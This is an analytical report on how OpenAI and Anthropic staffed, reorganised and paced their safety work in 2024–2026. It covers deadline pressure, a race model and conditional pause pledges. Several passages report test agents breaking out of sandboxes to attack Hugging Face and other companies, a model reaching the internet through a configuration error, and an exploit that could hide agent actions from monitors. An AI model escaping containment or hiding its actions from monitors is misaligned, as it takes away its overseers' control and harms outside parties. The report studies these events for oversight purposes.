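OpenAI has also given outsiders a role. In November 2026 it announced that staff from four organisations would become "embedded assessors". Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports that Altman had promised "employee-like access" in September. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety research group Nightingale, said that only two of the organisations seemed able to talk to employees and that none could read the company's Slack messages. Apollo Research, one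 of the four, said it must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation with an employee not on an approved list.

OpenAI replied that assessors can ask to speak to other employees and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time. Slack messages matter because formal reports usually contain the agreed conclusion, so an assessor who reads only the reports may not learn that an engineer had objected.

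### Four reorganisations at OpenAI

OpenAI has repeatedly moved the people who supply evidence for release decisions. News reports on these changes rarely give headcounts, so the number of people affected is mostly unknown.

OpenAI dissolved the Superalignment team, which worked on controlling AI systems more capable than people, in May 2024 after both its leaders resigned. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI governance researcher, said in *Exodus at OpenAI* (Goldman, 2024) that some of the team's remaining researchers moved to teams where they could continue similar projects. John Schulman, a co-founder who led alignment work, left for Anthropic that August. In response to Goldman's article, an OpenAI spokesperson said the company was proud of its safety record and believed in its scientific approach to risk. OpenAI had also created the Safety and Security Committee in May 2024. The committee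 could oversee decisions, while the Superalignment team had done research, and neither could easily do the other's job.

OpenAI's AGI Readiness team worked on whether the company and the wider world were prepared for artificial general intelligence, meaning autonomous systems that can do most economically valuable work. Miles Brundage, the company's senior adviser on the subject, resigned in October 2024 after more than six years. He wrote that neither OpenAI nor any other frontier lab was ready. According to Obsolete, he left partly because of limits on what he could publish. After he left, OpenAI disbanded his team, and other departments absorbed it. His former colleagues could continue individual projects, but OpenAI no longer had a team whose main task was to ask whether the company as a whole was ready.

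In February 2026, OpenAI broke up Mission Alignment, a team that promoted the company's stated mission among its staff and the public. This probably affected releases less than the other changes did, because the team's job was to explain the mission rather than test models. Josh Achiam, who had led the team, became chief futurist and had left OpenAI by August.

The change to OpenAI's Preparedness team is the most directly relevant to releases, because that team assessed catastrophic risks and helped design ways to contain them. According to a Financial Times report relayed in TNW's *OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks* (2026), OpenAI disbanded the team at the end of July 2026. Senior staff in existing teams took over its work, with different people responsible for subjects such as biology and cybersecurity. Nobody appears to have lost their job.

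OpenAI denied it had disbanded the team. It said it had research leaders for cybersecurity, biological and chemical risks, and AI self-improvement, who all reported to Saachi Jain, its head of safety. The Financial Times did not withdraw its report. In both accounts, the work is divided by subject, so much of the dispute is about whether the people doing it still form a team. OpenAI, which was preparing to go public, also described the change as streamlining.

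OpenAI's Preparedness team had been unstable for years. OpenAI moved its first head, MIT professor Aleksander Mądry, to work on AI reasoning in July 2024. His successor, Joaquin Quiñonero Candela, stepped down in spring 2025 and became an intern on a healthcare team. OpenAI told Obsolete at the time that several teams already shared the preparedness work, and that the Safety Advisory Group, chaired by Sandhini Agarwal, now handled all the governance. Dylan Scandinaro came from Anthropic to lead Preparedness in February 2026 and held the post for about five months. He stayed at OpenAI to work on the implications of self-improving AI.

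OpenAI had already spread out much of the work in 2025, then hired a new head, then divided responsibility again, so the 2026 change was not a simple move from one strong central team to none. None of the three heads lasted a year, which probably limited the team's influence even while it existed, because a new head needs time to learn who can fix a problem and to persuade those people to take it seriously.

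In the same month as the reported split, OpenAI merged its safety organisation back into research. TNW reports that Johannes Heidecke, then head of safety, left at the same time. The merger may give safety staff earlier access to new models, but it also puts them in the organisation whose work they have to assess.

### Whether to concentrate or disperse the staff

Much of the case for a central team depends on who controls the assessors' careers. An assessor who recommends delaying a model may cause the research manager to miss a launch date. If that manager also decides the assessor's pay and promotion, the assessor has a reason to find the evidence inconclusive. A separate head of safety can protect people who bring unwelcome results. Reporting lines therefore matter more than where people work, and OpenAI says its three subject leaders report to the head of safety.

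A central team can also connect risks that look manageable separately. For example, OpenAI's 2025 framework describes how a model that is good at hacking and can work for long periods without direction might get around its sandbox and monitoring, which would weaken the company's ability to track every other risk. A cybersecurity specialist may notice the hacking ability and a researcher on another team may notice that the model can work for long periods alone, but someone has to put the two findings together.

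After a central safety team is dispersed, OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group can in principle still connect findings from different subjects, because it receives the reports on each one. But its members are company leaders who presumably have other responsibilities, and a report can leave out an odd result that would have mattered in combination with others. Full-time colleagues who discuss unfinished work every day are more likely to make the connection, though a central team does not guarantee it. A former employee told Obsolete that details of OpenAI's safety procedures were so compartmentalised that it was hard to tell what the company had promised or who was working on it.

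Dispersing specialists among engineering teams also has advantages. A central team may receive a nearly finished model and write a careful report that the engineers treat as a formality. A specialist who works beside the engineers can object while they are designing a training task, before anyone has spent weeks on it. The specialist also knows which engineer can fix a problem and may have earned enough trust to get it fixed quickly. TNW notes that many security organisations have moved staff closer to engineering for this reason.

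Placing a safety specialist in an engineering team can fail if the specialist gradually becomes another engineer on the project, because the person assessing the risk is then under the same deadline pressure as everyone else. It can also leave gaps between teams, as happened during the Hugging Face incident, when ownership was unclear. The most promising design is probably to have specialists work with the engineers every day while a separate safety leader sets their priorities and judges their performance. A small central group would still have to look for risks that span more than one subject.

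The Astra episode is some evidence that OpenAI can still reach inconvenient findings under its dispersed arrangement. On 7 August, about a week after the reported split, OpenAI warned about the model's cyber capabilities. *Path to Astra* confirmed on 1 September that Astra met the Critical threshold. By November, OpenAI had also held back GPT-6.1 Astra because it needed more time to meet its safety standards. OpenAI would have been unlikely to do all this if it had silenced its assessors.

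But the first finding came too soon after the change to be much of a test, since the company was probably still using evaluations that the old team had helped build. The later decision on GPT-6.1 Astra is better evidence, though it doesn't show whether safety staff persuaded reluctant executives or the executives were already worried after the July incident. Knowing who first proposed the delay, and who opposed it, would help settle this.

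Comparing decisions before and after a reorganisation would provide better evidence. A company could record when someone first raised a problem, when a decision-maker saw it and when an engineer fixed it. If dispersing specialists gets them heard sooner, those intervals should shrink. The company could also publish how often assessors recommended a delay and how often leadership agreed.

The number of objections would be misleading without the number of serious problems discovered after release. Suppose assessors formally object to 20 of 100 planned releases before a reorganisation and 8 of 100 afterwards. If serious problems discovered after release fall from 5 to 2, the engineers are probably fixing more problems early. If those problems rise from 5 to 10, the assessors are probably missing problems or keeping quiet about them. More capable models could also cause either change, so the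 comparison would need releases of similar difficulty. It should also include problems that involve more than one subject, because dispersal is most likely to handle those badly.

### What departures show

The best-known figure on departures comes from Kokotajlo. He told Goldman in August 2024 that about 30 people at OpenAI had been working on AGI safety and only about 16 remained, a loss of nearly half. Goldman names ten people who had left the company that year, including Superalignment's leaders, Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, so the claim does not rest on his word alone. But Kokotajlo had resigned in April and was counting the later departures from outside.

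The figure covers only a narrow group concerned with future AGI systems. Many other safety staff at OpenAI worked on its existing models. Ordinary turnover is a poor explanation for the departures. If 20 percent of staff normally left each year, a group of 30 would lose about four people in eight months. Something particular to that group or period probably drove many of them out.

Kokotajlo thought that people were individually giving up as the company shifted towards products, and Leike publicly complained about the same shift. Kokotajlo said he could not explain every resignation. Some researchers may have left because their team no longer existed, they distrusted the leadership after the November 2023 board crisis, or a competitor offered them a better job.

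Most of the staff on OpenAI's original Safety and Security Committee also left or changed roles quickly. By April 2025, only two of the five, head of security Matt Knight and chief scientist Jakub Pachocki, were still in the same or similar roles, according to the newsletter Obsolete. Schulman and Lilian Weng, who had led safety, had gone to other companies, and Mądry had moved to reasoning research. A former senior employee told Obsolete that Mądry had at one point been the only person in a safety role with any real power. This is one anonymous opinion, but it illustrates how a reassignment can reduce a team's influence without changing its headcount.

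TNW names Heidecke, Achiam and Chloé Bakalar, OpenAI's ethics lead, as the notable safety-related departures of 2026. They left during a much wider turnover. Business Insider counted twelve executives who had left OpenAI that year, including people who ran sales and finance. Without separate departure rates for safety staff and everyone else, the 2026 exits are weaker evidence of a safety problem than the concentrated losses of 2024.

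A company loses experience when staff leave. If an evaluator leaves after three years, a replacement can read the test code but may not know which strange results turned out to matter. If several people leave at once, fewer remain to train their replacements. The field may lose less than the company, because people such as Schulman and Scandinaro moved between OpenAI and Anthropic.

A resignation is much weaker evidence of how much influence someone had. An influential researcher may leave for family reasons or more money, and an ignored one may stay because the work is interesting. Resignations are more informative when the person describes a particular recommendation, says who rejected it and has documents or colleagues to support the account. Low turnover does not show whether a safety team has influence either, since a team whose managers never ask it to delay anything may be comfortable.

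## How release deadlines and competition cut into safety work

Executives can limit safety work without overruling the safety staff, because they set the release date. A company has reasons to fix that date early, because teams outside research need to prepare for the launch. For example, sales staff make promises to customers, and engineers reserve the chips that will run the model. But at that stage researchers are still training the model and can't be sure when they will finish. If training overruns and the date stays the same, the safety staff have less time to test the final version.

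Suppose a company plans to release a model on day 60 and expects the final version on day 30. The safety staff plan 28 days of work: two to run automated tests, three to read the failures, ten for experts to try to misuse the model, ten to repair the safeguards and retest them, and three to write the report. If training overruns by 20 days and the release date doesn't move, they have ten days left. The automated tests, the reading and the report take eight of those, so the staff have to give up most of the expert trials and the retesting.

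Extended expert testing is easy to drop because no other step in the release depends on it. A missing safety report would delay the launch, and a missing test score would attract questions, but nobody outside the team would notice the absence of an attack that an expert would have found in the second week. Staff can also save time by testing an earlier version of the model, though later training may change how it behaves.

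Staff sometimes run a weaker version of a check. In October 2024 notes on its first year under its safety framework, Anthropic (2026) acknowledges that some of its evaluations lacked basic techniques for drawing out a model's abilities. One of these techniques, best-of-N, gives the model several attempts at a task and counts the best one. A model that succeeds at a dangerous task in 10 percent of attempts will usually fail a single-attempt test, but it has a 65 percent chance of succeeding at least once in ten attempts. The ten-attempt test is more realistic because an attacker can keep trying.

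Anthropic thought it was unlikely to have badly underestimated its models, and it didn't blame deadlines for the missing techniques. In another lapse, it finished a round of evaluations three days after the three-month limit in its policy, and it said the extra days had produced better tests. It then extended the limit to six months to avoid rushed work, which also lets it test half as often. Anthropic's account is useful evidence that time affects the quality of testing, because the company was describing its own tests.

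Launches also take up safety staff's time directly. David Robinson, who left OpenAI's Safety Systems team in October 2026 after three and a half years at the company, helped draft its Preparedness Framework and oversaw the safety reports for 12 frontier-model launches, according to The Indian Express' *OpenAI safety employee quits, says ‘time for trial and error is over’*. That is an average of one launch every three and a half months.

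These reports, called system cards, are valuable to outsiders, who have few other sources on how a company tested its model. But while evaluators are explaining their results for a system card, they can't prepare tests for the next model. Around a launch, safeguards engineers may also have to repair a classifier that blocks harmless requests. If this work takes three weeks per launch, an employee at a company with OpenAI's average pace spends about a fifth of the year on it. Preparation for the next model is easier to postpone, so the team may begin the next round of testing with outdated tests and even less time to improve them.

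### A model of the race

A company could postpone a release when the final version is late, but competition gives it a reason not to. In NYU Tandon's *What Went Wrong*, a short piece on the Hugging Face incident, Professor Justin Cappos said the "fundamental dilemma" is that competitive pressure gives companies little incentive to impose safety controls unilaterally.

*Racing to the precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) describes a similar dilemma mathematically. In the model, *n* companies race to build the first very powerful AI. Each has a capability *c*, a random number between 0 and *μ*, and chooses a safety level *s* between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). The company with the highest score, *c − s*, wins. Its AI works safely with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster.

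In the model, a company values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* stands for enmity. At *e* = 0, the company doesn't mind who wins, and at *e* = 1, it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster. How much a company can gain by cutting safety depends on *μ*, which measures how widely capabilities vary. If they vary widely, a small cut in safety will rarely change who wins.

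In an example with two companies, *μ* = 1 and *e* = 1, neither company knows its own capability or its rival's. Both start with a safety level of 0.8. Each wins half the time and succeeds in 80 percent of its wins, so each has an expected payoff of 0.40. If one company cuts its safety to 0.7, it wins about 59.5 percent of the time, and its expected payoff rises to 0.595 × 0.7, or about 0.42. Its rival has the same incentive to cut safety.

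Both companies stop cutting safety when they reach a level of 0.5, where the race is worth 0.25 to each. A company that cut its safety further to 0.4 would get 0.238, and one that raised it to 0.6 would get 0.243, so neither gains by changing its safety level alone. Economists call this a Nash equilibrium. The chance of disaster at this point is 50 percent. Both companies would have preferred complete safety, which would have been worth 0.50 to each.

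The same trade-off gives the general solution. If a company lowers its safety by a tiny amount *ε*, its chance of winning rises by *ε*/*μ*. Each extra win is worth *se* to it, so it gains *seε*/*μ*. But it also loses *ε*/*n*, because the 1/*n* of races it would have won anyway are now riskier. The gain and the loss are equal when *s* = *μ*/(*en*). If *μ*/(*en*) is 1 or more, the companies choose complete safety.

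Armstrong and colleagues also solved the model for companies that know their own capability and for companies that know everyone's. With *μ* = 1, their definitions give these chances of disaster:

| What each company knows | Two companies, *e* = 1 | Two companies, *e* = 0.5 | Five companies, *e* = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | 50% | 0% | 80% |
| Only its own capability | 67% | 56% | 83% |
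| Everyone's capability | 67% | 42% | 83% |

More companies and more enmity make a disaster more likely, and so, surprisingly, does more knowledge of rivals' capabilities. When everyone's capability is public, the leader's safety level depends on its lead over the company in second place. A leader with a capability of 0.9 can maintain a safety level of 0.6 if its rival is at 0.3, but only 0.1 if its rival is at 0.8.

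OpenAI and Anthropic watch each other closely. According to Hindustan Times' *How the Clash Between Money and Safety Created a Monumental Crisis*, OpenAI tried its latest internal model on a famous unsolved mathematics problem after seeing online rumours that Anthropic had already solved it. Rumours about a rival can therefore redirect research, but OpenAI isn't known to have skipped a safety test to make this attempt.

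Several of the model's assumptions are wrong for real companies. The race has no single finish line, and a company that releases an AI model a month late will probably lose some customers rather than everything. Each delay therefore does less damage, but the company faces the temptation to cut safety work several times a year.

The race model also assumes that only the winner's AI can cause a disaster. This understates the risk, because AI can do harm before its developer wins the race, as it did when agents that were still being tested broke into Hugging Face. The model also treats every precaution as a loss of speed, which is too strong an assumption. Removing training tasks that reward cheating can improve a product, and a serious incident can delay a developer longer than the precautions would have.

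Finally, the model assumes that each company chooses one safety level with known consequences. In a real company, staff disagree and nobody knows how much risk a skipped test adds, so the percentages in the table are not a forecast for the AI industry. The model is more useful for showing how companies that all want a safe outcome can still end up with a dangerous one.

### What staff have said about deadlines

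Most of the testimony about deadlines concerns OpenAI. In July 2024, The Washington Post reported that some members of OpenAI's safety staff had felt pressure to rush a new testing procedure for GPT-4o, which the company had released that May. They had about a week for the tests. One anonymous employee complained that the company had planned the launch party before it knew whether the model was safe to launch, a remark The Verge repeated in *OpenAI is plagued by safety concerns*. OpenAI replied that it had not cut corners, but admitted that the launch had been stressful for its teams.

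OpenAI disputed that the tests were inadequate, but its mention of stress is consistent with the employees' account of a rush. Their anonymous testimony is decent evidence that OpenAI set the release date first and fitted the tests to it, but much weaker evidence that the tests missed anything important.

When Jan Leike left OpenAI in May 2024, he said the company had put "shiny products" ahead of safety for several years, but he didn't single out a particular launch (Goldman and Kahn, 2024, *Top OpenAI researcher resigns, saying company prioritized ‘shiny products’ over AI safety*). He also said his team had struggled to get computing power, which fits the reports that OpenAI broke its pledge to the team. Altman replied that Leike was right that the company had a lot more to do, and said it was committed to doing it. Leike spoke on the record and had direct knowledge, so his statement is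 good evidence of OpenAI's priorities, but it is little evidence of how long anyone had to test a model.

In April 2025, the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had cut testing time for some staff and outside testers from months to days. Testers had six months for GPT-4, released in 2023, and one said some dangerous capabilities emerged only after two months. Former staff also objected that OpenAI sometimes tested earlier versions of a model instead of the one it released.

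OpenAI answered that automated tests had made its evaluations more efficient and that the versions it tested were essentially the same as those it released. Outsiders can't check either claim without the test records. The drop in testing time from months to days is based on different models and perhaps different kinds of testers, so it doesn't show how much OpenAI cut its testing overall.

The best-known complaint from Anthropic came from Mrinank Sharma, who led its Safeguards Research team and left in February 2026 with a public letter warning that "the world is in peril". Entrepreneur's *AI Researchers Are Quitting OpenAI and Anthropic* notes that he didn't say why he was leaving. He wrote that he had repeatedly seen how hard it was to let values govern actions, and he described constant "pressures to set aside what matters most" (Tech Brew, 2026). He may have meant commercial pressure,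 but he named no deadline or decision, and his warning covered crises other than AI. The letter is therefore poor evidence that Anthropic shortened its safety work.

Much stronger evidence came in September 2026 from a New York Times investigation, which DT Next republished as *OpenAI Ignored Employees Who Warned It Wasn’t Doing Enough About Security*. Months before the Hugging Face incident, two employees emailed top OpenAI executives to say that the company was not adequately monitoring its newest models during testing. Executives told them that the tests had to move as quickly as possible so that OpenAI could release the models on time. The employees said the company added no security measures in response.

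The reporters saw messages in which the employees raised their concerns, so there is written evidence for this part of the story. According to the article, the executives themselves gave the release date as the reason for moving fast. The claim that nothing changed afterwards is weaker because it comes from the workers themselves. The article doesn't establish that better monitoring would have prevented the break-in. The New York Times discloses in its report that it is suing OpenAI over copyright.

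OpenAI said it was committed to safety, took reports of security problems seriously and had internal channels for raising them. Its spokesperson, Drew Pusateri, said the company was improving its security but recognised "a need to move faster". He added that it had slowed some AI development. He doesn't seem to have disputed the executives' reply to the two employees.

Work that doesn't hold up a launch is easy to postpone, and the same investigation gives an example. In September, the Objective-See Foundation, a security and privacy research nonprofit, reported a flaw that could expose a ChatGPT user's entire chat history on a compromised device. Patrick Wardle of the foundation said the report sat in OpenAI's bug bounty programme until he contacted friends at the company and its chief information security officer. They responded quickly, and OpenAI fixed the flaw. OpenAI says it acted immediately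 on flaws that outside researchers reported, but it may not be counting the time Wardle waited before his report reached the right engineers.

Robinson, who had worked on many launches, wrote in an October essay in The Atlantic that OpenAI "sprints from one launch to the next" without enough care, and that people there trust themselves to solve problems as they arise, as quoted in Mint's *‘No place to grow artificial minds’*. He wanted AI companies to draw more on safety expertise from other industries, such as aviation and nuclear power. OpenAI responded that it was working with more outside evaluators and that it pauses training or holds back models when it needs to slow down.

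Robinson's experience gives weight to his judgement of the pace. But he complains mainly about the company's culture, and the published extracts don't mention any specific test that staff skipped. The 2026 emails therefore remain the best evidence that a deadline affected a particular safety decision, while Robinson's account suggests that the problem was general.

### Pauses that depend on competitors

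Competition also affects companies' written rules. PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development* reports that Anthropic's original policy required it to pause the training of more powerful models if it could not keep up with the necessary safety measures. Anthropic could always revise the policy, and had warned that it might if competitors didn't make similar commitments. But many readers understood the policy as a promise to pause whatever competitors did.

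Anthropic dropped that requirement in February 2026. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) has an appendix called "Commitments Related to Competitors". The July edition, *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), separates what the company plans to do in any case from the stricter measures it recommends to the whole industry. Anthropic commits to following the stricter measures only where it can be confident that other relevant developers are doing the same. Semafor reported that Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

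In April, Anthropic clarified that it can still pause whenever it thinks this appropriate. But safety staff have a weaker case for a pause than under the old rule, when they could argue that missing safeguards required one. Now they must often persuade executives that a pause is worth the commercial cost, even if competitors carry on.

Anthropic's reason is that the danger to society depends on what all developers do. If a careful company stopped while others continued, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace of development, and the careful company could no longer do safety research on the most advanced models. Anthropic said this situation had not yet arisen but looked likely enough to prepare for.

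The two-company race can produce an outcome close to the one Anthropic fears. Both companies start with a safety level of 0.5, and the chance of disaster is 50 percent. If one company switches to complete safety and its rival changes nothing, the careful company wins only one race in eight, and the chance of disaster falls just slightly, to 44 percent.

But the rival now faces a slower competitor, so it can take more precautions and still usually win. Its best choice is a safety level of about 0.82, which lowers the chance of disaster to about 12 percent. Even the careful company is better off, because the race is now worth 0.33 to it instead of 0.25. These figures follow from the model's definitions, though the 2013 paper doesn't discuss one-sided promises. They hold only if the rival believes the promise and no third company keeps up the pressure. An unconditional promise may therefore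 achieve more than Anthropic's argument implies, though its effect would probably be smaller in an industry with several close competitors.

Conditional promises would work even better if all the companies made them and could check on each other. In the model, both companies would then choose complete safety. In reality, companies don't let competitors inspect their tests, so each can hold off until it has proof that the others are complying. A single important developer that refuses to take part could also release everyone else from the stricter measures.

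*Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) keeps OpenAI's requirements in place by default but allows the company to relax them if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI would first have to confirm that the risks had changed, announce the adjustment publicly and judge that it wouldn't meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. The company also promised to keep its own safeguards more protective than the competitor's.

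These conditions make it harder for OpenAI to retreat quietly. But OpenAI itself would judge whether it had met them, probably just after a competitor had launched a stronger product. OpenAI's rewrite of the framework may also change the conditions.

Google DeepMind wrote in the 2025 version of its Frontier Safety Framework that its decision to adopt the framework's measures may depend on whether other organisations adopt similar ones. This condition leaves more room for judgement than OpenAI's list of steps.

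Critics of Anthropic's change objected that safety frameworks had gained support as promises to delay any model whose safeguards weren't ready, and that making an exception when competitors are careless removes much of their value. GovAI also contrasts the old commitment to pause with Anthropic's newer position that some commitments make sense only under certain conditions. The critics have a point, because a company is most likely to want an exception when competition is fiercest, which is also when its safety staff most need a firm rule. Anthropic can reply that a promise it would break under pressure is worth little and that it is better to admit this in advance.

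### Reasons to spend more time on safety

Competition can also favor safety work. A company whose model attacks another business may lose customers, face investigations, and have to stop work while it finds out what happened. OpenAI paused some of its training after the incidents of 2026. If a few extra weeks of testing prevented such an incident, the delay would harm the company less than the incident would have.

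Companies can also compete on safety. According to Hindustan Times, Anthropic researchers first saw the Hugging Face incident as proof that their approach to product development was safer. They had less reason to think so after Anthropic disclosed in late July that its own test agents had attacked outside companies. A reputation for safety can attract customers and staff, but these people usually can't tell whether a company is careful or just lucky until something goes wrong. A company therefore benefits immediately from skipping a test, and any penalty comes later, if at all.

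In September 2026, the leaders of Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and xAI each agreed that AI development needed to slow down. In November, OpenAI wrote that its new safety requirements were slowing its releases. Both suggest that pressure for safety can outweigh pressure for speed. Sceptics replied that rising computing costs gave OpenAI and Anthropic financial reasons to put off their stock-market listings. A delay is therefore better evidence of safety staff's influence if the company names the test or safeguard it was waiting for.

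Shorter tests may also be better than they sound, because agents speed up the automated tests and a model that differs only slightly from its predecessor may not need a full new set of expert trials. Under its policy of "iterative deployment", OpenAI releases systems and strengthens safeguards as problems appear, which also lets staff learn from real use that no laboratory test would reproduce. Robinson thinks the time for trial and error is over. The policy suits small, reversible failures much better than severe ones, and it can't protect anyone from a model that does damage before its release.

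But automation does little to speed up checks that need human judgement, such as finding new ways to misuse a model. A company that cuts its testing from months to days has probably dropped some of this expert work too. It could settle the question by publishing the date its staff received the final version, the tests they had planned and the ones they finished.

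## Moving staff from product to security work in 2026

In April 2026, Anthropic moved roughly 150 product engineers to security work, and in November it began a second move of well over 100 people. OpenAI also redirected staff after its agents broke into Hugging Face in July, but it hasn't said how many.

### Anthropic's reassignment in April

In early April, Anthropic's security team began a company-wide effort to strengthen defences, which took priority over other work, including research, where necessary. Anthropic had concluded that its exposure to attack was growing faster than its defences. Its Mythos model was capable enough for well-resourced attackers to want to steal it. Employees were using autonomous agents on a scale that ordinary access controls and monitoring couldn't handle. And the company was adding infrastructure so quickly that a security team of fixed capacity would fall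 further behind.

The 150 product engineers moved to security, reliability and privacy work. Some researchers also moved temporarily from pretraining or reinforcement learning to safeguards and security, though Anthropic doesn't say how many. Product teams stopped developing most new features. Assuming its workforce grew at a constant rate, Anthropic had about 3,200 employees at the time, and the engineers were nearly 5 percent of them. The engineers outnumbered the 119 safety staff Glass.ai had found at the company a month earlier.

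Each team had to meet strict exit criteria before it could return to its earlier work. Anthropic hasn't published these criteria. For a team that runs a customer database, one might be that no employee has permanent access to the records and that all temporary access is logged. Exit criteria protect the security work better than an end date, because a manager can't reclaim the engineers just because a launch is near. That protection depends on who judges whether a team has met the criteria, which Anthropic hasn't said either.

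Most teams had met their criteria by early summer, so most of the reassigned staff were presumably free to go back after about three months. Anthropic does not say how many did or whether any stayed in security.

Besides blocking outbound traffic and reducing the number of privileged accounts, the engineers and the security team made Anthropic's internal services verify each other's identity before they communicate, so an intruder who controls one machine can't simply request data from another. The company also retired old configurations and shared services, isolated its workloads more strictly, and began recording more of what happens on individual machines. Shared services can connect systems that are supposed to be separate. OpenAI's agents used one such service, an internal software store, to reach the internet and each other.

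### Why the April date matters

Anthropic described its April reassignment of 150 engineers in a post on 31 August that also explained its response to three incidents it had disclosed on 30 July. Several news reports conflated the two. ITPro's *Anthropic resumes model testing after recent cyber incidents* said the company "is seconding" the engineers, as if the move were new. Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* and CNA's *Anthropic resumes AI cyber evaluations after Claude hacking incidents* mentioned the engineers without giving the April date. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks*, dated the move correctly.

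The correct date makes the reassignment evidence that Anthropic was willing to interrupt product work over a risk before it faced a public scandal. That evidence is weaker because it comes from the company itself, a month after the disclosures, when it had an obvious reason to show that it had acted early. The date also means that the largest known transfer of staff into security at a frontier company didn't prevent the incidents.

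Anthropic says the effort missed evaluations, especially those run by third parties. It monitored some high-risk evaluations as they ran, but for most it only ran automated reviews on a sample of the transcripts afterwards. The July disclosures concerned a third party's test environment, where someone had left internet access open by mistake, so closing Anthropic's own clusters did not address the problem.

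The missing precautions would have taken fairly little work. Anthropic now asks outside testers to check before every evaluation that the sandbox is closed, to have the model look for ways out under close supervision, and to confirm that each task is solvable. It also asks them to phrase boundaries as instructions. A model told "You do not have internet access" may decide, when it finds a connection, that the internet is simulated. Telling it "You should not access the internet" makes that mistake less likely.

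A handful of people could have written and checked these rules in the spring. Ten of the 150 engineers would have supplied 30 person-months in three months. The gap was therefore probably due less to staffing than to the scope of the effort, which covered the systems Anthropic ran itself and largely left out those its partners ran.

The company later responded to the incidents by pausing external cyber evaluations of pre-release models, briefly pausing its internal ones, and stopping higher-risk training environments for several weeks. During the pause, staff built a classifier that blocks an escape attempt before the model's command runs, ends the task and alerts a person. By 31 August most reinforcement learning had resumed, but some environments still needed manual review.

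### OpenAI's pauses from July to October

Immediately after the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI stopped using frontier models in its research clusters for any run that could execute code or use tools with internet access. It restored a limited way to run code fairly quickly. OpenAI says staff then reviewed the workloads one by one to decide whether each could safely resume.

This kind of pause also stops safety research, which uses the same clusters and often needs models that can run code. OpenAI therefore moved safety and alignment workloads to the new, more secure environments first. Restarting work in order of commercial value would have left safety researchers idle for longer.

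OpenAI also paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for deployment. According to Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026), this was the first time it had paused parts of its AI development over safety concerns. The company told reporters that its new safeguards were not a direct reaction to the Hugging Face incident specifically. Another reason for them was evidence that its Astra model might have critical cyber capabilities. But eight days later, in *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), OpenAI presented the stronger safeguards as a response to both the incident and the evidence about Astra.

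OpenAI's only statement about reassignment is one sentence in the same post: "We redirected staff to work on security, safety, and alignment." OpenAI doesn't say which teams they came from, how many people moved or when they would return. It says the work took substantial engineering effort and delayed frontier research at significant cost, so many of these people were probably research engineers, though OpenAI doesn't confirm this. Unlike Anthropic in April, OpenAI mentions no general halt to new product features.

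In the same weeks, OpenAI was dividing up its Preparedness work, though it denies having disbanded the team (Engadget, *OpenAI denies disbanding its preparedness team*, 2026). So people new to safety work arrived while some specialists who might have guided them were changing roles.

OpenAI restarted its largest reinforcement-learning run on 28 August, after putting the new security requirements in place, but was still holding back some smaller experimental runs on 1 September. Later in September, a research model used a configuration error to get limited internet access, and OpenAI again paused training of its most capable models. Training resumed on 1 October after a further security overhaul, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). By November the company had also held back GPT-6.1 Astra, which gave existing staff more time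 before a release.

OpenAI had spent the weeks before the September incident hardening its research systems, with controls designed so that one compromised workload wouldn't by itself provide a route to the internet. One configuration mistake still let a model out. The restrictions may have reduced what the model could do, since its access was limited and OpenAI contained it, but the security work evidently couldn't end after a short burst in August.

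During the second pause, OpenAI relied heavily on agents to search for weaknesses. The agents tried to break out of their restricted environments and found previously unknown flaws, which OpenAI fixed before it resumed training. OpenAI says the findings included escapes from hardened virtual machines, new paths to the internet and communication between isolated tasks. Agents can do much of this searching without more security staff, but people still have to decide which fixes are good enough.

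Two outside reviewers, METR and Redwood Research (a nonprofit that studies how to control AI systems), also found an exploit in a pilot review earlier in the year. They reported on 22 October that it could have let agents hide hundreds of their actions from OpenAI's monitors. OpenAI told them it had patched every vulnerability affecting its production safeguards, but they had not verified the fixes.

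Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee who co-founded the nonprofit Guidelight AI Standards, told Nolan that the pauses at both companies were a good first step. But he objected that they were "ad hoc decisions to slow down" and said serious preventative controls still seemed to be missing. The September escape gives some support to his point about controls.

### Anthropic's second move in November

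On 30 November, Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, announced that the company had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. He said Anthropic mainly wanted time to improve the security of the model's weights and its alignment (StanislavKrym, 2026, *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*). Amodei said that no incident had prompted the delay. Anthropic may extend the delay if it isn't satisfied with its progress by January, according to WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*.

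Anthropic had already moved dozens of technical employees to alignment, security, monitoring and safeguards, mostly from its reinforcement-learning, pretraining and inference (running trained models) teams. Mathur reports in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* that it was moving more than 100 others, including some senior technical leaders. The largest known group moved in April had come from product engineering, whereas the later group knew much more about how Anthropic trains its models, which suits work on alignment and monitoring.

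The delay sacrificed a lot of progress by industry standards. METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier. At that rate, a six-week delay loses as much progress as a twelve-week delay would have in 2025. Anthropic also paused the general release of new advanced models, according to Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*. Investors don't seem to have minded. The company's shares rose 15.9 percent on the day of the announcement, though other news may have contributed.

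Mathur reports that Anthropic had found and fixed more than 18,000 security issues in its internal systems. That number is hard to interpret without knowing how serious the issues were. If each took two hours of human work, the total would be 36,000 hours, or about 225 person-months. Claude may have done much of the searching and repair, so the human effort could have been far smaller. But AI tools can find flaws faster than a security team can check the fixes, which gives a company a reason to borrow staff even if it thought it had enough a year earlier.

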